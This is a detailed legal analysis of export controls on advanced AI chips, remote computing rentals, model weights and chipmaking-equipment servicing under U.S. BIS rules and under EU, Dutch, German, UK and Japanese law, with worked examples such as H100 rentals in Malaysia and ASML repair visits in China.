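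The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves or sells the chips. The owner or operator must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original import. Sellers must tell buyers about this duty, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS also set aside the de minimis rule for foreign servers that contain covered U.S. chips. It can inform a company directly that a specified shipment needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

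**Existing rentals.** A data centre that gave Chinese companies "significant" computing power before the rule was published must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the 12 million threshold to apply here too.

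**Recommender systems.** Operators need no licence for computing power that Chinese companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", the tools that rank products in an online shop or posts in a social media feed, provided BIS receives a report on the arrangement. BIS judges that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking and must not generate text, images, audio, video or software, so an online retailer that also uses the chips to write product descriptions loses the exemption. An operator relying on the exemption needs to know what its tenant is running, but it may have promised the tenant not to look.

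**The 50% test.** In the preamble to the rule, BIS also interprets the older section 744.23. It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if the company bought them, directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than half of the total computing power. Because the remote-user test depends on the customer's share, it can apply to a rental far below 12 million TPP.

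### The five added countries

Separately from the data-centre control, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

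The Bureau of Industry and Security can add more countries, and the Commerce Department threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the U.S. export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. The rule also tightens checks on foreign foundries, so that a Chinese designer cannot easily replace rented chips with chips of its own design made abroad.

### Renting 600 or 900 chips in Malaysia

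By National Law Review's calculation, exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The table applies this to the Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia and logs in from Shanghai, assuming that the operator imported the chips lawfully and that the rental begins after 19 November 2026.

| What the Chinese company rents | Aggregate TPP | Share of the operator's chips | Does the operator need a U.S. licence? |
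|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s in a data centre with 4,000 | 9.5 million | 15% | No |
| 600 H100s in a data centre with 1,000 | 9.5 million | 60% | Not under section 744.24, but yes on BIS's reading of section 744.23 |
| 900 H100s in a data centre with 4,000 | 14.2 million | 22.5% | Yes |
| 450 H100s in each of two linked data centres with 2,000 each | 14.2 million | 22.5% | Yes |
| 900 H100s in a data centre with 4,000, only to recommend products | 14.2 million | 22.5% | No, if BIS receives the required report |

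A second Chinese tenant could change the result in the first row. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests that BIS would add the two tenants together. If it did, and the second tenant rented 300 chips, the operator would be above the threshold even though neither customer is. But BIS's preamble also refers to access for "an entity" in the singular, so an operator could argue for counting each tenant separately. The two readings lead to very different customer checks, and the industry can ask BIS which one applies during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

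The threshold is fixed in TPP, so fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them are enough, and a tenant with 600 would have 21.6 million TPP. Five of Nvidia's large racks, which hold 72 B200s each, exceed the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule let a small buyer import more than twice the new threshold each year without a licence.

The rule will also affect the operator when it orders more chips. Malaysia is one of the five countries, so the operator's supplier needs a licence for any new shipment unless the operator belongs to a U.S. company. The supplier must also ask about the operator's other customers, so an operator that wants to keep its Chinese tenants confidential may be unable to find a seller.

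### Does ECRA allow this?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which rest on its powers over items and end uses. This is convincing for new shipments. If BIS can block chip exports to a Chinese company's own data centre, it can also ask whether a Malaysian buyer intends to rent the chips to that company. The regulated act is still an export, and the rental is the buyer's intended use of the chips.

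The rules are harder to apply to chips that are already abroad. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. A data centre that served Malaysian banks and now gives a company in Shanghai the use of 900 chips has arguably changed both. But the operator has only sold a service, and BIS's 2009 opinion held that such a service was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale concludes that BIS appears to be claiming broader authority under ECRA, because it is positioning itself to regulate the services of foreign companies as well as the export of chips. Wiley's alert is more cautious and describes the rule as materially narrowing the old position without, on its face, entirely overturning it.

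BIS's legal case is weakest for rentals that began before November 2026 and continue unchanged, because nobody exports anything and the use of the chips stays the same. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. BIS threatens operators that miss the 90-day deadline with "future export restrictions", which are clearly within its power even if a penalty for the existing rental might not be. In effect, an operator has to get a licence for its old customers if it wants to keep buying U.S. chips. An operator that needs no more chips has less to fear, unless its main tenant is Chinese and the 50% test applies.

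BIS also weakened its own case by earlier supporting a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the legislation. An agency can reasonably ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it makes it less persuasive to claim that the new control merely extends the old ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

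A court would probably uphold the control on new shipments. The outcome for the change-of-use provision is harder to predict, and the licence requirement for unchanged rentals has little support in the statute. As with the U.S.-person control, though, a court may never consider these questions.

### The claim that rentals were already covered

BIS presents the 50% test as an interpretation of an existing requirement. According to the preamble, section 744.23 "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments with Chinese companies as recipients or end users, since the words "for an entity" also cover shipments on those companies' behalf. BIS therefore invites companies that broke this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. On this view, an operator that imported chips in 2024 mainly for a Chinese tenant violated U.S. law two years before BIS published the interpretation.

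BIS's reading has some merit, because "for" is a broader word than "to". If a Chinese company pays a newly founded Malaysian firm to import 5,000 chips and uses all of them, the chips are for the Chinese company in any ordinary sense. An export control that ignored this would be easy to evade.

But the reading is much less natural for a general cloud provider with one large Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and companies have several arguments against them. BIS had published opinions that rentals were not subject to the EAR, and the 2023 rule did not expressly reverse them. In May 2025 BIS treated the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use. If many of these arrangements already needed a licence because of who the main customer was, BIS would have had good reason to say so in that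 guidance. Jones Day, writing after publication, still describes the new rule as addressing a gap.

The 50% figure is also hard to use in practice because Section 744.23 applies when someone ships or transfers the chips, and an operator may not know then what share each customer will use two years later. A Chinese tenant can also pass 50% because another customer leaves. If BIS tried to punish a company for a rental before November 2026, the company could argue that it had no fair notice of the test, and the argument would be strong unless the chips had been bought for the Chinese company from the start. For rentals after that date, BIS has publicly stated how it reads the section.

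### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS control remote access as well as exports, re-exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026, but neither it nor the Senate bill, S. 3519, was law in mid-November. Both will lapse if they have not passed both chambers when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, so new sponsors may have to start again with different committee chairs. WilmerHale reports some bipartisan support for the idea.

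Even with the Remote Access Rule in place, the bill would add to BIS's powers. With an explicit power over access, BIS would not need to describe a rental as a transfer of chips, and it could require licences for rentals that began years ago. It could also regulate data centres inside the United States. Section 744.24 does not cover these because their chips have not been exported, as National Law Review explains. The section requires a provider to have a licence to rent 900 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, but not to rent it the same number in Virginia. U.S. authorities can supervise domestic providers more easily, which may justify some difference, but a Malaysian or Dutch competitor could fairly object that the rule favours U.S. locations.

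The bill would settle whether BIS has the power, but it would largely leave BIS to choose the threshold, countries and exemptions. A later administration could use the same power to issue a much stricter rule, or it could issue none.

### Model weights after the AI Diffusion Rule

The chips matter to BIS because companies train AI models on them. In January 2025, BIS controlled the models directly by adding their weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry applied to closed models, whose weights are not published, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. A special version of the foreign direct product rule extended it to some weights produced outside the United States. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) argued that advanced models increasingly let laypeople write code or use scientific tools that once required specialised skills.

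The Remote Access Rule removed both the entry for model weights and its foreign direct product rule, but it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States thus went back to controlling the hardware without a separate entry for the weights.

Unpublished model weights from the United States may still be subject to the EAR as an item not on the Commerce Control List, so a developer could usually send them to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. The developer would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List, or to someone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. These controls no longer apply if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, because the EAR excludes published information.

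The Remote Access Rule can still affect the transfer of a model indirectly, through the computers the developer rents. Suppose a European developer trains a model on 2,000 H100s in a Norwegian data centre and licenses the weights to a Chinese company. BIS's explanation of "for an entity" includes data-centre customers who provide models to Chinese companies, so the data centre and its chip supplier may need a U.S. licence because of the developer's licensing deal. If the developer had trained the same model in Texas, section 744.24 would not apply.

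### Interfaces and distillation

Most users never receive a model's weights. They send questions to the developer's servers through a website or programming interface and get answers back. By the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, this is a service, not an export of the model. The answers might raise a separate issue if they contained controlled, non-public technical information, but BIS would then be regulating that information, not access to the model. U.S. law also prohibits an American developer from knowingly helping a customer with a weapons programme.

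Whether the Remote Access Rule covers access through an interface depends on what BIS means by "providing" models to a Chinese company. One natural meaning is offering a model for use over the internet. Under that reading, a U.S. developer that runs its model on 50,000 chips in a foreign data centre could need a licence because it has one paying customer in Shanghai. That would depend on whether BIS counts all 50,000 chips or only the computing power that serves that customer. The narrower count better fits the wording of the threshold, which concerns access "to or for" Chinese companies. Few single customers would use the equivalent of 758 H100s by querying a model, though a large Chinese app built on a foreign model might.

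Distillation is harder to control. A developer collects many answers from an existing model and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer can gain some of the first model's abilities without obtaining its weights, so entry 4E091 would not have prevented distillation. The answers are ordinary text, and the developer can collect them through many small accounts or a reseller.

If a Chinese developer copies a model by training its own on the model's answers, BIS can require a licence for the computing power when the training uses more than 758 rented H100s outside the United States, as it can for any other training. Section 744.24 does not apply to training on chips inside China. The preamble to the Remote Access Rule lists "algorithmic theft" among the dangers of advanced AI, but the rule treats it as something Chinese companies might do with rented chips and does not restrict copying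 a model through its answers. The developer of the original model has to rely on its terms of service and on detecting the accounts that collect the answers.

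## What European law can reach: the EU, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom

A Dutch engineer who repairs a Dutch machine in China with Dutch parts and information often does not need a U.S. licence. Whether she needs a European one depends on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, and on what the Netherlands has added to it. Annex I of the regulation is the EU's common list of controlled items. National authorities decide whether to grant licences, which the regulation calls authorisations.

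### Exports and technical assistance

The regulation is much stricter about sending know-how than about helping in person. An export includes sending software or technology outside the EU's customs territory by e-mail, telephone or other electronic means, and "making available in an electronic form" such software or technology to people there. A toolmaker therefore exports a repair manual if it stores the file in Eindhoven and gives a customer in Shanghai the password. A phone call counts if the caller describes the technology. Exporting anything on Annex I requires an authorisation, even for a civilian purpose.

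Technical assistance covers support with repairs, development, manufacture, assembly, testing and maintenance, and "any other technical service". It can be instruction, training, consulting or passing on skills. The definition covers help given from the EU into another country, help that an EU resident or company gives while abroad, and help given to a foreign resident visiting the EU. But such help needs an authorisation only in a few situations, nearly all involving weapons.

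A lot therefore depends on the medium. If an engineer stands beside a machine in Shanghai and explains from memory how to adjust it, she is giving technical assistance. If she explains it by phone from Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, she is exporting technology. The EU also has no deemed-export rule. A Chinese trainee who learns the procedure in a Veldhoven classroom receives technical assistance, and an export occurs only if he takes files home or ASML sends them later. U.S. rules treat all three conversations as releases of technology if the information is subject to the EAR.

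### When technical assistance needs an authorisation

Under Article 8, a provider needs an authorisation if the assistance relates to an item on Annex I and the national authority has informed the provider that the item is or may be intended for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
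- parts for military items that someone exported from a member state without the required authorisation.

A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. A company that does not know of such a use and has not been told of one by the authority can send its engineers without an authorisation.

Article 8 exempts public information, basic research and assistance to close partners such as the United States and Japan. It also exempts the minimum assistance necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item "for which an export authorisation has been issued". Oddly, this covers a machine that ASML shipped to China under a Dutch licence but not the same model shipped years earlier, when it needed no licence. The distinction has some logic, since the authorities have at least examined the customer for the licensed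 machine.

Member states may extend Article 8 to unlisted items and require an authorisation when a provider has grounds for suspicion. Neither option adds a new end use. A government therefore cannot use Article 8 to require a licence for repair work just because a plant makes advanced chips, as BIS does with the U.S.-person control.

### Does the 1989 arms embargo on China count?

In June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, the European Council of heads of state and government declared an embargo on trade in arms with China. The EU has never lifted it. But the Dual-Use Regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by "a decision or a common position adopted by the Council", a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The 1989 declaration does not meet this definition, because the European Council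 is a different body from the Council of ministers and EU law had no common positions until 1993.

The literal reading is stronger, but one could argue that the Council gave the China embargo the required form in 2008, when it adopted a common position on arms exports. That position obliges member states to refuse licences that conflict with their commitment to enforce EU embargoes. However, it requires governments to respect embargoes and does not impose one on China. The EU's lawmakers could also have mentioned declarations when they rewrote the regulation in 2021. National authorities apply the test, so two of them could reach different answers.

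Suppose a Chinese plant makes radar chips for the army alongside chips for phones. If the arms embargo on China counts under EU export control rules, the Dutch authorities could require a licence for an unlisted spare part going to the plant's military line. They could also require one for a visit to repair a listed machine on that line, even if no parts are supplied. If the embargo does not count, they would have to show a link to weapons of mass destruction to require either licence.

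Even then, the control would not cover the whole Chinese chip industry, because military end use is defined narrowly. The definition covers building an item into military equipment, using production or test equipment to make or maintain military equipment, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes military equipment. A plant that sells the army the same ordinary processors it sells to other customers probably falls outside this definition. The embargo question therefore matters most for plants known to make military products.

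### National lists and their limits

Article 9 lets a member state require a licence, for reasons of public security or human rights, for items not listed in Annex I. The Netherlands used it in 2023 for chipmaking equipment. A government that uses Article 9 must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which publishes all the national lists.

Article 10 lets member states require licences based on a list that another member state has published, but the list does not automatically bind their exporters. If only the Netherlands has listed an optical module, a German supplier needs a licence to ship it to China only once the German authority has informed it that the module may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. Exporters could also try to avoid the Dutch control by sending a Dutch module to Germany first, but Article 11 allows the Netherlands to require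 a licence for that shipment if the sender knows the module will leave the EU unprocessed.

Article 9 covers exports of "dual-use items", meaning goods, software and technology, so it gives governments no power over labour. A member state could try to license repair work at advanced Chinese plants through a separate national law. But the regulation's preamble places cross-border technical assistance under the EU's competence, so a company could argue that the member state had no power to pass such a law. The government could reply that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. It is hard to predict who would win. Sanctions are a separate route, which the EU has used to restrict services for Russia.

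The EU's common control list, Annex I, has changed since CSIS concluded in March 2025 that the EU could not itself require controls on semiconductor technologies. In September 2025 the European Commission added a series of items that the Netherlands had mostly controlled on its own, including the more precise immersion lithography machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Since 15 November 2025, every member state has had to require a licence to export them. But Article 17 ties changes to Annex I to commitments that governments have accepted in treaties and in regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the Commission still cannot add a chipmaking tool only because it considers the tool dangerous.

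### Cloud storage and rented chips

The regulation mentions the cloud only in its preamble, which treats it solely as a place to send data and suggests general licences or "harmonised interpretations" to reduce the paperwork. Uploading listed technology to a server outside the EU is therefore an export in principle, even if the company only wants to store its own files. The regulation has no equivalent of the U.S. exception for end-to-end encrypted files.

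Renting out computing power is different because the customer receives no listed software or technology. A data centre in Rotterdam that rents 900 H100s to a Chinese company exports nothing under the EU definition. BIS reached the same conclusion about cloud services under U.S. rules in 2009. Even if an authority classified the rental as a "technical service", and therefore as technical assistance, Article 8 would still require a link to weapons, so an ordinary Chinese AI developer could rent the chips without an EU authorisation. The operator must consider section 744.24 of the EAR, but there is no similar European rule.

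Trained models are easier to fit into the regulation because their weights are a file, which a member state could treat as software or technology and put on a national list under Article 9. The Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, which explains its newest export-control power, gives software and technology for AI as an example of what the power could cover. Using Article 9 to license *access* to a model or a chip would be much harder, because nobody exports an item.

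### The Dutch Strategic Services Act

Dutch customs law covers physical exports, and the Strategic Services Act (Government of the Netherlands, *Wet strategische diensten*, 2024) covers transfers and services that involve no shipment. The act makes it an offence to send listed software or technology abroad electronically without a licence, or to breach Article 8 of the EU regulation. It adds two bans of its own. Article 3 prohibits technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction, whether or not a listed item is involved, though the minister can grant exemptions. Article 9 prohibits assistance with military goods for an end user in a country under an arms embargo. The act takes its definition of an arms embargo from the EU regulation, so the doubt about China applies here too.

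These two bans apply to Dutch nationals and residents of the Netherlands even when they travel or work abroad. The act does not extend Dutch criminal law in the same way to assistance that breaches Article 8, which covers only help given from the EU or by people and companies resident or established there. A Dutch engineer who moves to Shanghai to work for a Chinese chip plant therefore may not help with nuclear weapons, but Dutch law does not prohibit him from repairing lithography machines there.

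The act originally gave the minister no power to control electronic transfers of technology beyond Annex I. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, noted in the Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het voorstel van wet* (2024) that the government had considered such a power unnecessary in 2011 and still saw no need for it when it adapted the act to the 2021 regulation. The Council asked what had changed, and the minister pointed to the speed at which advanced software and technology now reach the market. Parliament approved the power in the Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet strategische diensten* (2024).

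The government said it could already put technology on a national list under the rules for goods. But it also told parliament that the amendment would let authorities act against companies that ignore a licence requirement for intangible transfers. This suggests a weakness in the chipmaking controls in force from September 2023. ASML needed a licence to e-mail listed technology, but prosecutors might have struggled to punish it for doing so without one. By November 2025 the government was citing the new power as a legal basis for its equipment list.

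### What ASML needs a Dutch licence for

The Dutch list took effect on 1 September 2023 under the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). The government added older immersion machines on 7 September 2024 and more equipment, including some measuring and inspection tools, on 1 April 2025, as the trade minister announced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025). The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shortened the list to account for the new Annex I.

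The lists separate ASML's machines by two measurements. One is resolution, the smallest feature a machine can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less. The Dutch list calculates resolution as a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture of the lens, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. With the usual 193-nanometre light, the aperture must be at least 1.07. In air the aperture is always less than 1, so the entry covers only immersion machines, which have water between the lens and the silicon.

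The other measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed. Machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less moved to Annex I in 2025. Those between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, which include ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, are still on the Dutch list. Neither list covers immersion machines with a larger overlay.

For the machines on the Dutch list, ASML also needs a licence to export the following:

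- specially designed parts and accessories;
- equipment designed to raise the number of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, that the machine processes per hour by at least 1%;
- software specially designed for the development, production or use of the machine;
- technology that is "required" for its development, production or use.

Similar controls apply to the more precise machines, mostly through Annex I, but one difference could matter for repairs. The Dutch list used to cover technology for the "use" of these machines. Its conversion table replaces that entry with Annex I's entry 3E001, which has traditionally covered only development and production. If 3E001 is still worded that way, a repair manual for a more precise machine is now less strictly controlled than one for an older machine. The government clearly did not intend this, because it treats the scope of the controls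 as unchanged in its explanatory note.

The entries have other limits. Under the definitions in Annex I, which also apply to the Dutch list, "required" technology is only the part responsible for the controlled performance, and "use" covers the same six activities as in U.S. law, also joined by "and". Annex I generally exempts the minimum technology needed to repair a machine whose export the authorities have approved. ASML can also ship standard pumps, seals and cables without a Dutch licence, though some may need a U.S. one.

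In written answers to the lower house of parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), then trade minister Reinette Klever explained that the Netherlands controls the export of services "in the form of" specially designed parts, software and technology. For maintenance, this leaves out labour. Her successor, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, indirectly confirmed this in the Government of the Netherlands' *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026), when he described a licence requirement for maintenance at certain plants as something the MATCH Act could introduce. His government opposes the act's extraterritorial reach.

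The Netherlands judges each application by the goods, the stated use and the customer, without a presumption of denial or a rule specific to China. An authorisation normally lasts up to two years, so the government can cut off spare parts for machines already in China by not renewing it. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the government was likely to do so, according to NL Times. Klever did not confirm the report and told parliament that a licence requirement does not mean a refusal. According to the Dutch technology site Computable, ASML called the September 2024 extension an administrative change because the company would now apply to The Hague for licences it had previously needed from Washington.

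### The service visit under Dutch law

Suppose an ASML engineer who lives in Eindhoven visits an advanced Chinese plant to repair an NXT:1980i. The plant has no known link to weapons, and the Dutch authorities have not told ASML otherwise.

**Parts.** ASML needs a licence to send a specially designed module from the Netherlands, but it does not need another to take the module out of its own depot in Shanghai, because the module has already left the EU. Modules that reached the depot before September 2024 needed no Dutch licence. If ASML sells the plant a module from a depot in South Korea, EU law treats the sale as brokering and requires an authorisation only for weapons-related uses. ASML must still notify the Dutch minister before it first brokers such a deal.

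A software update that ASML wrote specifically for the machine needs a licence, whether the engineer carries it on a laptop or the plant downloads it.

**Labour.** She can clean, align and repair the machine without a licence. She can also fit a part that has already arrived.

**Teaching.** She needs no licence to explain the repair to the plant's staff from memory, even if the information is on the Dutch list. If ASML e-mails them the same information, it needs a licence unless the exception for minimum repair information applies. The Dutch controls are weakest here because a talk can teach the same procedure as an e-mail. A long manual of exact settings is harder to deliver from memory, so the gap is more useful for passing on skills than data.

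If an ASML engineer in Veldhoven logs in to a machine remotely, reads its error messages and resets it, she is giving technical assistance and needs no licence. If she sends a new control program or describes listed technology over the phone, ASML is exporting that software or technology.

ASML could also send a Chinese engineer from a subsidiary in China. The subsidiary is not established in the EU, so Article 8 does not apply to its own work, even if the plant has military customers. Dutch law would cover only the parts, software and technology that the subsidiary gets from the Netherlands. This limits the value of licensing labour, because local staff could still do the work if visits from Eindhoven were banned. The U.S.-person control has the same limit.

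### Germany

Germany applies the same regulation and adds its own rules on technical assistance in sections 49 to 52 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance. Section 49 covers assistance related to weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and section 50 covers assistance for military end uses in countries under an arms embargo. Both apply to assistance that German nationals or residents give outside the EU. As under Article 8, a licence is required once the licensing office, BAFA, informs the person of the use, and people who already know of it must report it to BAFA. Section 51 covers assistance given inside Germany, for example to foreign trainees, and section 52 covers assistance for nuclear facilities in a few named countries.

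These rules are broader than Article 8. They depend on the purpose of the work, whether or not the machine is listed in Annex I, and they also apply to German citizens who have moved abroad. If a German and a Dutch engineer both live in Shanghai and service tools on a military production line, only the German could need a licence from home. But section 50 uses the EU regulation's embargo test, so the German would need one only if the 1989 declaration counts as an embargo. No section covers work for a plant merely because it makes advanced chips.

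Germany used Article 9 in July 2024 to put several chip and quantum technologies on its national list, much as the Netherlands had done.

### The United Kingdom

The EU regulation still applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's notice to exporters *NTE 2021/12* (2021). Great Britain kept a version of the EU's older 2009 regulation after Brexit and supplements it with the Export Control Order 2008. Together they require a licence to send listed technology abroad electronically. For weapons of mass destruction, the Order also covers unlisted technology and transfers by any means, including conversation.

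The Order's control on technical assistance, in article 19, is limited to weapons of mass destruction. It covers help with making, maintaining or using anything that the provider knows or suspects may serve such weapons, or that the government has warned may do so. The control can apply to British nationals and companies acting abroad, but an engineer who repairs a machine at an ordinary advanced chip plant in China needs no British licence for her labour.

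The UK avoided the EU's uncertainty about the embargo in May 2022 by adding China by name to the countries covered by its military end-use control. If the government informs a company that an unlisted part, program or file may be intended for a military end use in China, the company now needs a licence. This gives the UK clearer power than the Netherlands or Germany has over supplies to a plant with military customers. The control still does not cover engineers who bring only their skills.

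### Where the CSIS findings still hold

CSIS found in March 2025 that the allies it surveyed, which did not include the UK, applied service controls only to weapons of mass destruction. That understated the controls even then, because Article 8, section 50 of the German ordinance and the Dutch ban on assistance with military goods all extend to military uses in embargoed countries. But the finding is nearly right for Chinese chip plants, because the China embargo may not count under these rules and the definition of military end use excludes most of what the plants make.

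CSIS also quoted a former U.S. official, Kevin Wolf, who told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to export items and services to China that their U.S. competitors could not. The Netherlands has since extended its list twice, which has narrowed the difference in parts and software but not in labour and teaching. It has not adopted anything like the Entity List. Its minister told the Tweede Kamer that the measures apply to the products companies want to export, not to the companies themselves.

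The table assumes that the technology is not public.

| | Technology transfer | Servicing | Acts of nationals abroad | Remote computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Licence for Annex I technology sent electronically or carried out of the EU, but not for teaching in person | Labour on listed items needs a licence only if the authority requires one because of a link to weapons | Covers EU residents and companies, but not nationals who live elsewhere | No control on ordinary rentals |
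| Netherlands | As in the EU, plus technology on the national chipmaking list | Licence for specially designed parts and software; labour as in the EU, plus a ban on assistance with weapons of mass destruction | Bans on assistance with weapons of mass destruction, and with military goods in embargoed countries | No control on ordinary rentals |
| Germany | As in the EU, plus technology on the national list | Labour can need a licence for weapons of mass destruction or a military end use in an embargoed country, even on unlisted items | The same rules apply to German nationals | No control on ordinary rentals |
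| United Kingdom | Licence for listed technology; for weapons of mass destruction, transfers by any means | Labour needs a licence only for weapons of mass destruction; unlisted parts can need one for a military end use in China | Control on assistance with weapons of mass destruction | No control on ordinary rentals |

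## What Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese law can reach

Japan's export-control law applies the same rules to know-how taught in person and know-how sent in writing. Under European law, an engineer can usually explain a repair in person without a licence, even if she would need one to describe it in an e-mail. South Korea and Taiwan also have export controls, but they protect their chipmaking know-how mainly through secrecy laws.

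An export control restricts know-how based on where it is going, even if its owner wants to sell it. A secrecy law usually applies only when the owner has not agreed to share the know-how, whether or not it leaves the country. Such a law cannot stop a toolmaker from willingly repairing a Chinese customer's machine, because no secret has been stolen.

### How Japan controls technology

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act dates from 1949. Allen and Goldston's CSIS survey of allied controls traces the present system to 1987, when U.S. intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine was supplying the Soviet Union with machines for milling submarine propellers. Japan tightened the act under U.S. pressure. The act now covers goods under Article 48 and technology under Article 25, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the licences. METI's *Update on Japan's Export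 Controls* (2025) describes control lists with 15 categories, plus a sixteenth for the catch-all controls on unlisted items.

METI explains how it applies Article 25 in a notification to exporters, METI's *外国為替及び外国貿易法第２５条第１項及び外国為替令第１７条第２項の規定に基づき許可を要する技術を提供する取引又は行為について* (1992), which it amended in 2024. A licence is necessary for two kinds of transaction:

- providing listed technology in a controlled destination, whether or not the parties live in Japan;
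- providing listed technology, as a resident of Japan, to a non-resident from a controlled destination, wherever the two meet.

If an engineer from Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, teaches a listed procedure to a customer's staff in Shanghai, that is a transaction of the first kind. If the staff come to Japan for a week to learn it, that is a transaction of the second kind. A "transaction" is any agreement between the two sides, paid or unpaid. The rules also cover technology that a Japanese company obtained in one foreign country and passes on in another without bringing it to Japan.

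METI defines technology as specific information necessary to design, make or use goods. It can take the form of technical data, such as manuals and blueprints, or technical assistance, such as instruction, training and consulting. Because Japanese law treats technical assistance as a form of technology, teaching listed information from memory needs a licence. EU law controls technical assistance separately and much less strictly. Applicants for a Japanese licence are instructed to state how many engineers they will send or receive, and in one worked example, four people visit the applicant's factory for seven days.

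When METI reviews an application, it considers whether the technology will reach the stated user, whether that user will actually use it and control it properly, and whether anyone might use it in a way that threatens international peace and security. It can attach conditions, such as a report confirming where a machine was installed.

### Software in the cloud

Under METI's notification, a company that stores its own listed technology on a foreign cloud server normally needs no licence, because it does not intend to give the provider the technology. It does need one if it signs the contract knowing that the provider can read or use the files, or keeps the contract after finding out that the provider is doing so. The Japanese rule is more lenient than the EU regulation and, unlike the U.S. exception, does not require encryption.

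Japan is stricter about software that customers use online. If a company lets a customer in China run a listed program over the internet, METI treats this as providing the program, even if the customer cannot download it. Some programs qualify for an exemption. BIS took the opposite view in 2014, when it found that letting foreign customers use a program on a U.S. server was not an export.

Under METI's definitions, an operator that only rents out chips does not provide listed technology and appears to need no Japanese licence. It would need one if it also let the customer use a listed program, such as one for designing chips.

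### Residents under foreign influence

Until 2022, Japan did not require licences for transfers between residents, and foreigners counted as residents once they worked at an office in Japan or had been in the country for six months. A Chinese engineer could therefore join a Japanese toolmaker and receive listed technology straight away. Since 1 May 2022, METI has treated some residents as non-residents for this purpose:

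- people who work under contract for a foreign company or government and must follow its instructions or owe it a duty of care;
- people who receive large benefits from a foreign government, meaning at least 25% of their annual income, or have agreed to do so;
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or at its request.

The two main exceptions to the first group are people whose Japanese employer's instructions take priority by agreement and people who also work for a foreign company in the same corporate group.

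This test differs from the U.S. deemed-export rule, which depends on citizenship or permanent residency. A Japanese toolmaker can share listed technology without a Japanese licence with a Chinese citizen who lives in Japan and works only for the toolmaker, but it needs a licence to share the technology with a Japanese employee who has a side job at a Chinese chipmaker. The Japanese test seems a better guide to the risk than citizenship, and it does not penalise foreign staff for their nationality.

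The Japanese test is easy to evade because it relies heavily on what people say about themselves. An employer meets its duty of care for the first two groups if it collects a signed statement from each new employee and requires staff to report changes. A company rule that bans side jobs or requires staff to declare them meets the reporting requirement. For the third group, the employer has to act only if its contract documents make the foreign influence clear or METI warns it. An employee who conceals a Chinese contract may well pass the check, even though the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a more restrictive reading of the existing rules.

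### The equipment list and the wider catch-all control

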